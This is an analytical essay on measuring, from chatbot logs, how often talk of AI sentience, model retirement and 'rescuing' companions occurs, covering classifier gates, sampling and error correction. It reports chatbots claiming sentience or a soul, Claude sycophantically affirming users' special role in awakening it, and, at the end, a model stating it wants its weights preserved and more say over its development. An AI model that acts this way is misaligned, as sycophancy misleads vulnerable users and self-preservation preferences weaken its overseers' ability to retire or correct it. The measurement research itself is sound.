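The gate also affects which kinds of claim the study can find. A chatbot often mirrors a user's emotions, so its claims in an intimate conversation may mostly serve to make it sound warm. Its claims in a dry philosophical discussion are more likely to answer a direct question. The study mostly leaves out this second kind, though both are needed to learn what ChatGPT says about its own nature.

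This design is reasonable for a study of emotional well-being. The student is irrelevant to whether lonely people hear claims of sentience from a chatbot they depend on. The result is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of all conversations in which ChatGPT claims to be sentient.

### What the sentience rate means

Phang and colleagues present the classifier rates in charts and give no figure for sentience in the text. A reader can estimate a rate from the height of a bar but can't work out the number of flagged conversations.

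The widest comparison comes from a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, which the researchers anonymized before analysis. They included text conversations and two voice modes, the older of which converts speech to text, gets a written reply and reads it aloud. Sampling error is small with so many conversations. If a third of them were text and the classifier flagged 0.1% of those, that would be about 133 conversations, and the 95% range for the flagged rate would be roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Estimating such a low rate from the height of a bar on a chart could easily add as much error again.

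The gate creates a larger problem, because the recorded rate is the product of two shares:

$$r = g \times s$$

Here $g$ is the share of conversations for which the gate opens, and $s$ is the share of those that the sentience classifier flags. The formula leaves out claims made while the gate is closed.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 conversations pass the gate. The chatbot claims sentience in 2% of those (100 conversations) and in 0.1% of the other 95,000 (95 conversations). Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, the study records a rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.195%. It misses nearly half the conversations with claims, even though a claim is 20 times as likely in the emotional conversations that pass the gate.

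The gate can also distort comparisons. Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. Suppose the chatbot claims sentience in 0.2% of conversations in both modes, whatever the user's mood, but the gate passes 4% of text conversations and 20% of voice conversations. The recorded rates would be 0.008% for text and 0.04% for voice, a fivefold difference that reflects only the users' emotional state. Comparing heavy users with the control group could produce the same distortion.

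The reported differences may still be real. No earlier check decides whether the broad classifiers run, so skipped checks can't explain a higher rate of loneliness among voice users. But a difference in the sentience rate alone doesn't show that the chatbot made such claims more readily.

The researchers could have gauged the size of the problem with a small change, by running the sentience classifier on a random sample of the conversations it normally skipped. In the example with 95 hidden claims, a sample of 10,000 skipped conversations would contain about ten of them. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that the gate excluded a substantial number.

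### How far to trust the labels

Phang and colleagues tested each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations but didn't publish error rates. They present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise accounts of individual conversations. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and that accuracy depends on which model runs them.

As their main outside check, the researchers compared classifier results with survey answers from around 400 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, along with several narrow ones, such as those for affection and seeking support.

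That is decent evidence that the set of classifiers as a whole picks up emotional use, but poor evidence about the sentience classifier, because the survey had no question about whether ChatGPT had claimed to be sentient. The closest statement was that ChatGPT "displays human-like sensitivity", and someone could agree with that because ChatGPT gave tactful advice.

### Concentration among a few heavy users

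The study's clearest finding is that affective use is very uneven across users. Phang and colleagues analyzed the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered it, then ranked the users from lowest to highest.

For most classifiers, most users had none of their conversations flagged, or only a small share, such as less than 1%. The share rose sharply among the tenth of users with the highest shares, and for a small number of people it passed 50%. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may contain different people from the top tenth for seeking support.

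An average hides this pattern. Suppose a theme occurs in 10% of conversations for the top tenth of users and in 0.1% for everyone else. The average across users is then 1.09%, which describes neither group. The top tenth accounts for about 92% of that average, but a developer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that many people occasionally mention the theme.

The three themes may well be concentrated in the same way, since people who talk to a chatbot as a companion have more reason to ask about its feelings or its future, but the study doesn't establish this. After a retirement announcement, a very large number of users could each ask one question, which would make deprecation talk much less concentrated than the use of pet names. Software developers checking shutdown dates would also spread it beyond emotionally attached users.

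The heavy users were also an extreme group. To qualify, a person had to rank in the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day, at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. They triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and some, including Pet Name, Expression of Desire and Demands, more than twice as often. OpenAI still concluded that emotional engagement was rare, because the vast majority of the conversations it assessed had no affective cues.

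Since the labels had user IDs attached, Phang and colleagues could also look for changes over time. They fitted a straight line to the daily rates of each person with at least 14 days of activity. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small group's rates rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused a rise or something had changed in the person's life.

The same method would suit the deprecation theme. With a suitable classifier, OpenAI could have compared each user's conversations before and after it removed GPT-4o in August 2025. It could then have distinguished people who had long worried about losing the model from those who mentioned the loss only after the removal.

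### What users said about loss and change

The survey gives some indirect evidence about attachment. In mid-November 2024, OpenAI surveyed people in both groups through a pop-up and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. In three of the eleven questions, OpenAI asked whether respondents would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT for a period of time, if its voice changed significantly, or if its "personality" changed significantly.

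Phang and colleagues scored the answers from −2 for "Strongly disagree" to 2 for "Strongly agree". They report that both groups seemed sensitive to changes in voice or personality, and heavy users slightly more so. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, so some people who would dislike a new personality must have seen it as something else, perhaps as a tool they were used to.

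People gave these answers in November 2024, well before the GPT-4o protests, so they weren't repeating a campaign's slogans. A change of personality is also close to what many users later complained about when OpenAI replaced the model.

The questions still don't measure the deprecation theme. Participants had to predict how they would feel about an event that hadn't happened, and people may predict badly. Losing access "for a period of time" also describes an outage better than a permanent retirement. And people can be upset without mentioning it to the chatbot, so even a perfect survey wouldn't measure how often the subject comes up in conversations.

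The sample may also be unrepresentative, because people chose whether to answer and those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more willing to. The pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who talked to ChatGPT exclusively on their phones never saw it, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

### What consent made possible

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which handled privacy differently. Participants explicitly consented to let the researchers obtain their conversations and analyze data about them as individuals. OpenAI removed personally identifiable information before passing the text and audio to the MIT team. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the four weeks, producing 31,857 conversations.

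The researchers had the conversations themselves, so they could do more than store labels. They classified individual messages, scored how much people disclosed about themselves, and had a model summarize each conversation in one sentence before sorting it by topic. They could also count the same behaviour by conversation, as Phang and colleagues did, or by message, as Fang and colleagues did.

The researchers used their second set of classifiers, EmoClassifiersV2, only in the trial. It has 53 classifiers and no gate, so every classifier runs on every conversation. Each has clarifying criteria and its own internal validation set, and some have alternative wordings, which let researchers check whether an answer depends on how they phrase the question. These are improvements, and a sentience classifier in this format would run on the student's calm debate. But running all 53 on the platform's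 3 million conversations would take about 159 million classifications, more than four times as many as the original study used.

To measure how much the gate hides, the researchers could have run the original sentience classifier on all 31,857 trial conversations, with and without the gate, and had people read the ones where the results differed. Neither paper reports this comparison.

Participants also rated the chatbot's behaviour on a five-point scale from "unconscious" to "conscious". Researchers could match those ratings with the transcripts to check whether people who think a chatbot seems conscious talk to it about that. If most of them don't, counts based on logs would understate how common the belief is.

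The trial is much less useful for estimating prevalence. Participants received $100 for completing it and had to talk to ChatGPT every day, many of them about an assigned topic. The researchers also changed the chatbot's personality, telling the "engaging" voice to "express your feelings openly" and the "neutral" voice to keep its emotions in check. If the engaging voice claimed to have feelings, that might be a direct result of its instructions.

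The trial gives a reason not to apply the platform rates to people who type. On the platform, voice conversations triggered the classifiers more often than text conversations did. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, this difference didn't reappear, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. If so, the voice study's sentience rate depends partly on who chose to talk aloud, and it could be quite different among people who type.

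## From flagged conversations to a rate

To turn a count of flagged conversations into a rate, an analyst has to decide what to divide the count by and how to allow for the flagging tool's mistakes. Either choice can change the rate by a factor of several.

### One heavy user

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot service and send 10,000 messages in a week. One of them writes almost only about a model's retirement, and a perfect classifier flags every message on that topic, whoever sends it.

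| | Users | Conversations | Flagged conversations | Messages | Flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 1 | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 180 |
| Users who mention it occasionally | 4 | 40 | 5 | 400 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 940 | 0 | 7,600 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 15 | 10,000 | 200 |

The theme occurs in 2% of messages and 1.5% of conversations, and 5% of users mention it. If the heavy user had not used the chatbot that week, the message rate would have been 0.25%, the conversation rate 0.5% and the user rate 4%. The user rate is therefore the best guide to how many people care about a retirement, though it doesn't measure how much any of them talk about it.

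Real figures differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages contain them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, but it did so at least once with 18 of the 19 people. These last two figures don't apply to ordinary users, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm.

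A heavy user also makes the message rate much less certain than one would expect from 10,000 messages. One way to account for this is to recalculate the rate many times, each time from a new sample of whole users drawn at random with replacement. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a similar method for comments on scientific papers, drawing whole papers instead of users. In the invented week, about 37% of the samples would leave out the heavy user and give a message rate of around 0.25%. Samples that included this person twice would give about 3%.

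### Clio's two ways of sampling

When Clio samples conversations directly, it analyzes each transcript up to its latest turn. For a comparison of languages that used a sample of about 2.3 million, Anthropic sampled individual replies instead. This makes a conversation with 50 replies about ten times as likely to be included as one with five. Clio also analyzes the transcript only up to the sampled reply, so it misses anything said later.

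These two effects can shift the measured rate in opposite directions. Suppose 900 conversations have five replies each and 100 have 50 replies each. In ten of the long conversations, the chatbot claims to have feelings, starting in its 41st reply. Direct sampling gives the correct rate of 1%. With reply sampling, those ten conversations make up 500 of the 9,500 replies, or 5.3% of the sample. But the transcript includes the claim only if the sampled reply is one of the last ten, so the measured rate falls to about 1.1%.

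The two errors nearly cancel by chance. Reply sampling would have given 4.8% if the chatbot had made the claim in its fifth reply, or 0.1% if the claim had come in the last reply.

Timing could matter a lot for the sentience theme, since Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. Although that finding comes from an extreme group, it is a good reason to prefer direct sampling for this theme.

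Unequal sampling is fine if the analyst corrects for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The company samples risky-looking posts more heavily, then gives each sampled post less weight the more likely it was to be selected. A chatbot developer could similarly oversample conversations containing words such as "conscious" or "deprecated", as long as every other conversation kept some chance of selection.

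But weighting can't restore missing text. In the example with the 41st reply, dividing each sampled conversation's weight by its number of replies would give 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Clio would also need the full transcript.

### Why most flags can be wrong

*Sensitivity* is the share of conversations with a given theme that a classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of conversations without the theme that it does not flag. Suppose the sentience theme occurs in 0.1% of one million conversations, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

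| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Theme absent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 10,890 conversations, but only 900 of them contain the theme. The measured rate is 1.089%, nearly eleven times the true rate. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the conversations without the theme, but these outnumber the conversations with it by 999 to 1.

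Dobi and colleagues note that at this prevalence, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half the flags wrong. OpenAI compares its estimates to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small measurement differences can change its figures significantly.

False positives also make changes harder to detect. If the theme became twice as common, the classifier would flag 11,780 conversations instead of 10,890, an increase of only 8%. A developer watching the number of flags after retiring a popular model might easily miss the doubling.

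### Correcting the rate

If the analyst knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, a standard formula can recover the true rate. Call the true prevalence $\pi$, the measured rate $p$, the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$. The measured rate combines correct flags and false ones:

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for labels from language models:

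$$\pi = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is exactly 0.1%.

The correction needs an extremely accurate figure for specificity. Suppose the analyst believes specificity is 99%, but it is actually 98.9%. The classifier now flags 11,889 conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, more than double the true figure. If the true specificity were 99.1%, the formula would give a negative prevalence.

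An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity distorts the estimate far less than an error of a tenth of a point in specificity. If the true sensitivity were 80% and the analyst still assumed 90%, the corrected estimate would be 0.089%.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it by comparing the model's rate on that sample with its rate on the full data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares a version of this method with Rogan–Gladen. The method still needs labels, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about one real case, too few for a good starting estimate.

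### How many conversations people would have to read

To estimate specificity, people have to read conversations without the theme and see how many the classifier flagged. If the specificity is about 99%, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of $d$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{d^2}$$

| Margin of error in specificity | Conversations without the theme to read |
|---|---|
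| ±1 percentage point | 380 |
| ±0.1 points | 38,000 |
| ±0.05 points | 152,000 |
| ±0.01 points | 3.8 million |

Even after people had read 152,000 conversations, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%. The last row is impossible in practice because it would require more conversations than the study contains.

Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries. If people read the same number of conversations that lacked the theme, and the classifier flagged none of them, its specificity could still be as low as 98.5%.

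Reading this many conversations would break the promise that researchers can study them without reading them. Anthropic's auditor found private information in about 10% of raw conversations. At that rate, people who read 152,000 conversations would see private information in roughly 15,000 of them.

Removing names first would help only partly. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) had people check a model's labels on a sample of 407 police reports of car crashes. After two rounds of automated redaction, 37% of those reports still contained a name, address or other identifier.

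Developers could estimate the classifier's error rates using chats that people have agreed to share, but it may make different mistakes on those than on other chats. People may hold back their most intimate conversations, for example. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, and warn that convenience samples can give the wrong rates. The error rates can also change when a new chatbot replaces an old one, particularly if the new one hedges more about its feelings.

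Reading only a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the example, people who read 1,000 of the 10,890 would find about 83 real cases. Scaling that up gives an estimate of about 900 real cases among all the flags, give or take 190, and the analyst doesn't need to know the specificity. Moore and colleagues read every message that their model had flagged for two of the most sensitive labels, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

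I think this is the best compromise, though it still means reading some private conversations, and a classifier for emotional themes will tend to select intimate ones. It also leaves out the 100 conversations that the classifier missed, which are hard to find because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about one.

Rafe and Das show how to deal with both problems in a large collection. They estimated how many of about five million Texas crash reports mentioned a pregnant person in the crash. A keyword search selected 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the selected reports, where real cases were common, so small errors in specificity mattered little. To find cases the keywords had missed, they also had the model check about 500,000 of the remaining reports, and people read those it flagged or found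 borderline. The final estimate was 5,467, with a 95% range of 5,306 to 5,577.

Talk of AI sentience would be harder to count this way. Police officers generally use a small set of words to mention a pregnancy, but a chatbot can claim to have feelings without using "sentient", "conscious" or even "feel".

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports a more typical result, from 2,977 UK police incident logs. Correction lowered the estimated prevalence of every type of vulnerability, because the model had flagged too many logs. The ranges stayed wide, especially for the rarer types, partly because people had checked only a limited number of logs.

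A better classifier would reduce the amount people have to read. At 99.99% specificity, it would produce only about 100 false flags in the example, alongside the 900 correct ones. If people read 6,000 conversations without the theme and found no false flags, they could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.05%.

### Fiction and role-play

Fiction is probably the biggest source of false flags for these themes, because robots in stories often claim to be alive and plead not to be switched off. Suppose 5,000 of the million conversations contain a fictional AI character, and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of them. That adds 1,000 false flags, as many as there are real cases. The number could also jump when a popular robot film comes out, which would look like a change in how people talk to chatbots.

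Telling a classifier to ignore fiction can create the opposite error. Phang and colleagues' prompt excludes stories that a user wants help writing but doesn't mention role-play. A model could reasonably treat a long romantic role-play as fiction and ignore a sincere question in the middle of it.

When Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers, it found both false positives and false negatives. The classifiers often flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, but flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These classifiers detect harmful content, so the figures don't apply to talk about sentience, though a classifier for such talk would probably misjudge fiction too.

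Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements. Their model received each message with only the three before it, so it could have missed a fictional setting that the user established earlier. Some sincere behaviour also looks like role-play, such as the elaborate rituals participants performed to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot between sessions.

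Across all 28 of Moore and colleagues' labels, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time on a sample chosen to include many flagged messages. Agreement among the readers themselves was only moderately good, at 0.613 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree this often about what counts, reading more conversations won't settle specificity to a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers recommend "healthy uncertainty" about proportions based on a model's labels.

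### Adjusting for long conversations

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and one flag is enough to count the whole conversation, a ten-message conversation has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance.

The adjustment that Phang and colleagues tested gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a conversation has $N$ classified messages, $m$ of them flagged, and a standard conversation has $K$. If $N$ is at least $K$, the conversation's score is

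$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ messages picked at random include none of the flagged ones, so the score is the chance that they include at least one. Shorter conversations still score 1 if they contain a flag and 0 if they don't.

If a conversation has $N = 100$ messages and $m = 1$ is flagged, a random sample of $K = 10$ messages has a 90% chance of missing the flagged one, so the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. With five flagged messages, it would score about 0.42.

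The adjustment reduces the effect of a single false flag, but it reduces the effect of a single real mention equally. If a chatbot asks a user once in 100 messages to save it from deletion, that conversation counts a tenth as much as one in which it asks once in ten messages. That weighting makes sense for a study of how emotional a conversation is overall. For rescue talk, where one request may be the whole finding, having a person or a second model check the flagged message would be better.

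In the trial, the adjustment left the pattern across levels of use broadly similar, though the heaviest users scored relatively lower. The researchers reported unadjusted scores by default. The adjustment wouldn't work on the labels from their study of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because those labels cover whole conversations, not single messages.

### What a count of zero can rule out

If a perfect classifier finds nothing in $n$ randomly chosen conversations, the true prevalence is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a theme with a prevalence of $3/n$ would have only about a 5% chance of never appearing in the sample. Finding none in a million conversations therefore puts the prevalence below about three per million. On a service with 100 million conversations a month, that could still be up to about 300 conversations a month.

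If the classifier misses some real cases, the limit rises to $3/(n \times Se)$, where $Se$ is the classifier's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 20%, zero flags in a million conversations would be compatible with up to 15 real cases per million, or 1,500 a month on the same service.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case among AI agents that carry out transactions. A judging model that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect flagged nothing in one batch, so the Rogan–Gladen formula had nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate is uninformative about true prevalence. That conclusion is too strong if the sample is large and the sensitivity is known, but a developer will rarely know the sensitivity for a theme it has never found. For example, a classifier could catch every statement like "I am conscious" but miss all those like "part of me will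 be gone on Friday".

A count of zero also doesn't rule out the theme in conversations that the classifier never checked, such as those that the gate in the OpenAI–MIT study excluded. The limit applies to conversations, not people. If the million conversations came from 50,000 randomly chosen users, a count of zero from a perfect classifier would show only that fewer than about 0.006% of users (60 in every million) had raised the theme in that period.

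## What developers have reported

The main studies that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about real conversations give a partial rate for talk of AI sentience and no rate for talk of deprecation or rescue. The partial rate comes from the OpenAI–MIT study, which charted how often ChatGPT claimed to be sentient, but only in conversations that had already shown signs of emotional need.

Several other figures cover related topics, including emotional conversations, attachment to a chatbot and the emotions that Claude expresses. *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) comes closest to the rescue theme. It reports groups of Claude users trying to preserve an AI companion.

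| Developer and measure | Sample | Unit | Figure | Closest theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: emotional conversations | 4.46 million conversations, April 6–18, 2025 | Conversations | 2.9% | Sentience |
| Anthropic: severe attachment to the AI | 1.5 million conversations, December 12–19, 2025 | Conversations | About 0.08% | Rescue |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 sounding happy while discussing consciousness | 250,000 transcripts from early use | Probably conversations in which Claude sounded happy | 3.87% | Sentience |
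| Anthropic: neutral emotional tone in Claude Mythos Preview | Internal and external use, 2026 | Interactions | 88–96% | Sentience |
| OpenAI: possible emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.03% | Deprecation |
| OpenAI: users choosing GPT-4o | ChatGPT users, January 2026 | Daily users | 0.1% | Deprecation |

### Consciousness as a topic

Anthropic's 2024 results from Clio included a cluster about dreams, consciousness and altered states. The size of this cluster can't be used to measure how often people talk about AI sentience. It could include conversations about lucid dreaming or meditation, and it could miss conversations about whether Claude is conscious if those were grouped under philosophy or AI.

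In its 2025 study of support and companionship, Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations as affective. Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it.

The study mentions AI consciousness once, as a subject of philosophical discussion in conversations with 50 or more user messages. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these conversations discussed it, only that conversations this long were not the norm. Some coaching conversations also dealt with "existence and consciousness", but that could easily mean the user's own rather than an AI's.

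AI sentience could come up in more than the 2.9% of conversations that the study counted as emotional, because some discussions of it would fall outside that count. Claude 3.5 Haiku sorted the conversations into counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, two kinds of role-play and "other", and the study left out any conversation that fitted only "other". It would therefore have excluded a calm debate about whether Claude has experiences. It would probably have kept a conversation in which a user mourned a retired model, but counted it as counselling or companionship.

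The analysis ignored files and attachments, according to Anthropic's methods appendix. This could also explain why the rescue theme was missing. People who want to move a chatbot's personality to another model often need to store it somewhere, and a file is an obvious choice. If a user uploaded a page of "memories" and typed only "please read this and be her again", Haiku would have had very little evidence that this was a rescue.

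The appendix also reports that no emotional category had more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. Anthropic concludes that a few heavy users aren't driving the results, but adds that such users may still exist. The number is weak evidence about how unevenly people use Claude for companionship, because a small random sample rarely catches the same person twice. Suppose Anthropic sampled 1 conversation in 100 (an invented fraction) and every companionship user had 20 during those two weeks. Users in the sample would still average only 1.1 sampled conversations each.

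Anthropic drew the sample in April 2025, nearly four months before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether that removal led people to talk to Claude about losing a model.

### Users who tried to preserve an AI

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. They also measured four conditions that might make this more likely: attachment to the AI, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state.

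The researchers started with 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with little bearing on the study, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation on seven scales from "none" to "severe" and summarized the relevant behaviour. They used Clio's method to cluster the summaries.

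On the attachment scale, a user's attachment is mild when they look forward to chatting with the AI, moderate when they have started to prefer it to friends for emotional support, and severe when their sense of identity or self-worth depends on it. Anthropic puts the rates at about 1 in 150 conversations for mild attachment, 1 in 450 to 500 for moderate and 1 in 1,200 for severe.

When the researchers clustered the conversations with severe attachment, they found talk of the AI's feelings and its future, although a rating on this scale doesn't depend on whether anyone mentions either subject.

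In one cluster, users built elaborate systems to keep an AI companion's identity intact between sessions. They wrote memory documents, kept shared journals, designed "consciousness preservation" systems and planned how to move the companion to other platforms. Many treated the companion as a conscious being with a birthday and a home. The cluster's description includes the phrase "I must save him", but quotations in these descriptions are illustrative, not users' exact words.

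In another cluster, users believed they had a special ability to awaken an AI's consciousness and gave themselves titles such as "Keeper" and "Memory Guardian". The AI often agreed that the user had a special role.

Copying a companion to another platform clearly fits the rescue theme. Keeping its memories from one session to the next is borderline, since no model is being retired or replaced. The cluster's description includes grief over lost sessions and panic about the relationship ending, but not a company switching off a model. So even this cluster, which looks very relevant, may contain little talk about deprecation.

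Sharma and colleagues give these clusters' names, severities and descriptions but not their sizes, which can be roughly estimated from other figures in the paper. About 1,250 conversations, or 0.08% of the sample, showed severe attachment, so no cluster of severe cases can be larger than that. The 65 clusters of moderate or severe attachment held 4,150 conversations, an average of about 64 each. If the preservation cluster was average-sized, it made up about 0.004% of the sample, or 1 conversation in 23,000.

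That would be a rate for deeply attached users only. Someone who cheerfully asks for a script to back up a chatbot's memories, or for help with a petition, shows no severe attachment and would not be in the cluster. Haiku may well have removed the script request at the start as purely technical, and would almost certainly have removed a software developer's question about a retirement date.

One cluster description covers users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. Its list of subjects includes "AI consciousness and corporate abuse" alongside surveillance, fraud and aliens. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements, but the description doesn't link particular actions to particular beliefs. It refers to "approximately 50 instances", which is probably the number of summaries given to the model that wrote the description, rather than the size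 of the cluster. Clio normally gives that model 50 summaries from each cluster, and the description of a different cluster, about people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, also refers to about 50.

AI consciousness therefore came up in conversations that scored highly on different scales. It also came up in a cluster about moral and spiritual guidance, where the AI sometimes claimed to have a soul. Under the researchers' instructions, a statement like "You are literally communicating with a divine consciousness" counts as a distortion of reality, and severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But that scale also covers conspiracy theories, bad medical claims and overconfident guesses about a love interest's thoughts. Adding the scales together would not give a rate for the sentience theme.

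### How reliable the attachment rate is

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe". Attachment was among the scales with the highest exact agreement.

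Fifty conversations are far too few to test a rate of 1 in 1,200. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated attachment as severe in 0.04% of all conversations, about half of the severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates and say that the cluster summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

The researchers also tested the first step, in which Haiku removes irrelevant conversations, on 5,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Haiku removed 9% of those that Opus 4.5 rated as moderate or severe for attachment or one of the other three conditions. This suggests that the published rates are slightly low. But Haiku kept about 22% of the test conversations and only 7% of the main sample, so the two sets differ, and Haiku may have removed a different share of the relevant conversations from the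 main sample.

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes from late 2024 to late 2025 in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. The four conditions became more common as a group, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People who left ChatGPT after losing GPT-4o could have added to that rise later, but they can't have started it, because OpenAI didn't remove the model until August. The rise could also come from a change in who leaves feedback, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

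The week in December was poorly timed for finding conversations about deprecation. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, less than three weeks after the sampling ended. By then the model accounted for only 0.02% of usage, which would be about 300 conversations in the sample. Even if one in ten of those had mentioned its retirement, that would be 30 conversations, or 0.002% of the total, and Clio might have discarded a cluster that small.

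A developer studying retirement talk would do better to sample conversations with the model about to be retired. If 10% of those mentioned the retirement, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 500 examples. The rate would apply only to that model's remaining users, who may be unusually attached to it.

### Emotions that Claude expresses

A chatbot that expresses joy or distress is, at least on the surface, claiming to have feelings. Anthropic's reports on Claude's apparent emotions in real use are therefore relevant to sentience talk, although many such expressions are just politeness.

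The run on early conversations with Claude Opus 4, which looked for apparent distress and happiness, produced a cluster that Anthropic's system card for the model describes as deep, playful exchanges with users about consciousness and the nature of reality. This cluster had a share of 3.87%. Writing fiction together accounted for 2.57%, and solving technical problems for 2.24%.

These figures are almost certainly shares of the conversations in which Claude seemed happy, not of all 250,000. Otherwise, Claude would have joyfully discussed consciousness in nearly 10,000 conversations, a larger share than all emotional conversations made up in the 2025 study. The cluster's share of all conversations is its reported share multiplied by the share of conversations in which Claude seemed happy. If Claude seemed happy in 1% of conversations (an invented figure), the cluster would make up about 0.04%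 of the total.

Even the corrected figure would cover only part of the sentience theme. If a user asked Claude whether it was conscious and Claude gave a measured "I don't know", neither would sound happy or distressed, so the run would probably have missed the conversation. Newer models tend to give that sort of answer.

Anthropic reports a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and cites this in explaining why it let Claude end some conversations. Anthropic doesn't describe the model's retirement as a trigger, but there could still be a smaller cluster of conversations in which it was one.

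Anthropic had language models judge the emotional tone of replies from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare part of the model's system card, the share of neutral interactions in deployment ranged from 88.9% for external access to 96.0% for coding work inside Anthropic. Negative emotion appeared almost exclusively when the model had failed at a task and the user was criticizing it.

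This is decent evidence that the model's retirement was not a common cause of distress in these interactions, but it doesn't show how often the subject came up. If a user asked Mythos Preview when it would be retired and it calmly gave a date, the judge would rate the reply as neutral.

An emotional reply also needn't contain a claim to have feelings. "I'm so sorry, that was my mistake" could count as negative emotion, but few people would read it as a statement about the model's inner life. So the share of interactions that weren't neutral, 4% to 12%, doesn't measure how often the sentience theme came up.

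Later results look similar. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's emotional tone in deployment as roughly neutral and comparable to that of recent models.

### Interviews and simulated users

Retirement does come up in Anthropic's welfare research, but mostly when somebody interviews a model about its situation.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which conducted 259 interviews with two unfinished versions of the model. The model reliably said it wanted Anthropic to preserve its weights after deprecation. It also said it wanted more say in its own development and a way to leave some interactions. When the interviewers asked whether it was conscious, it said it was uncertain, but when pressed for a more definite answer, it usually gave a qualified yes.

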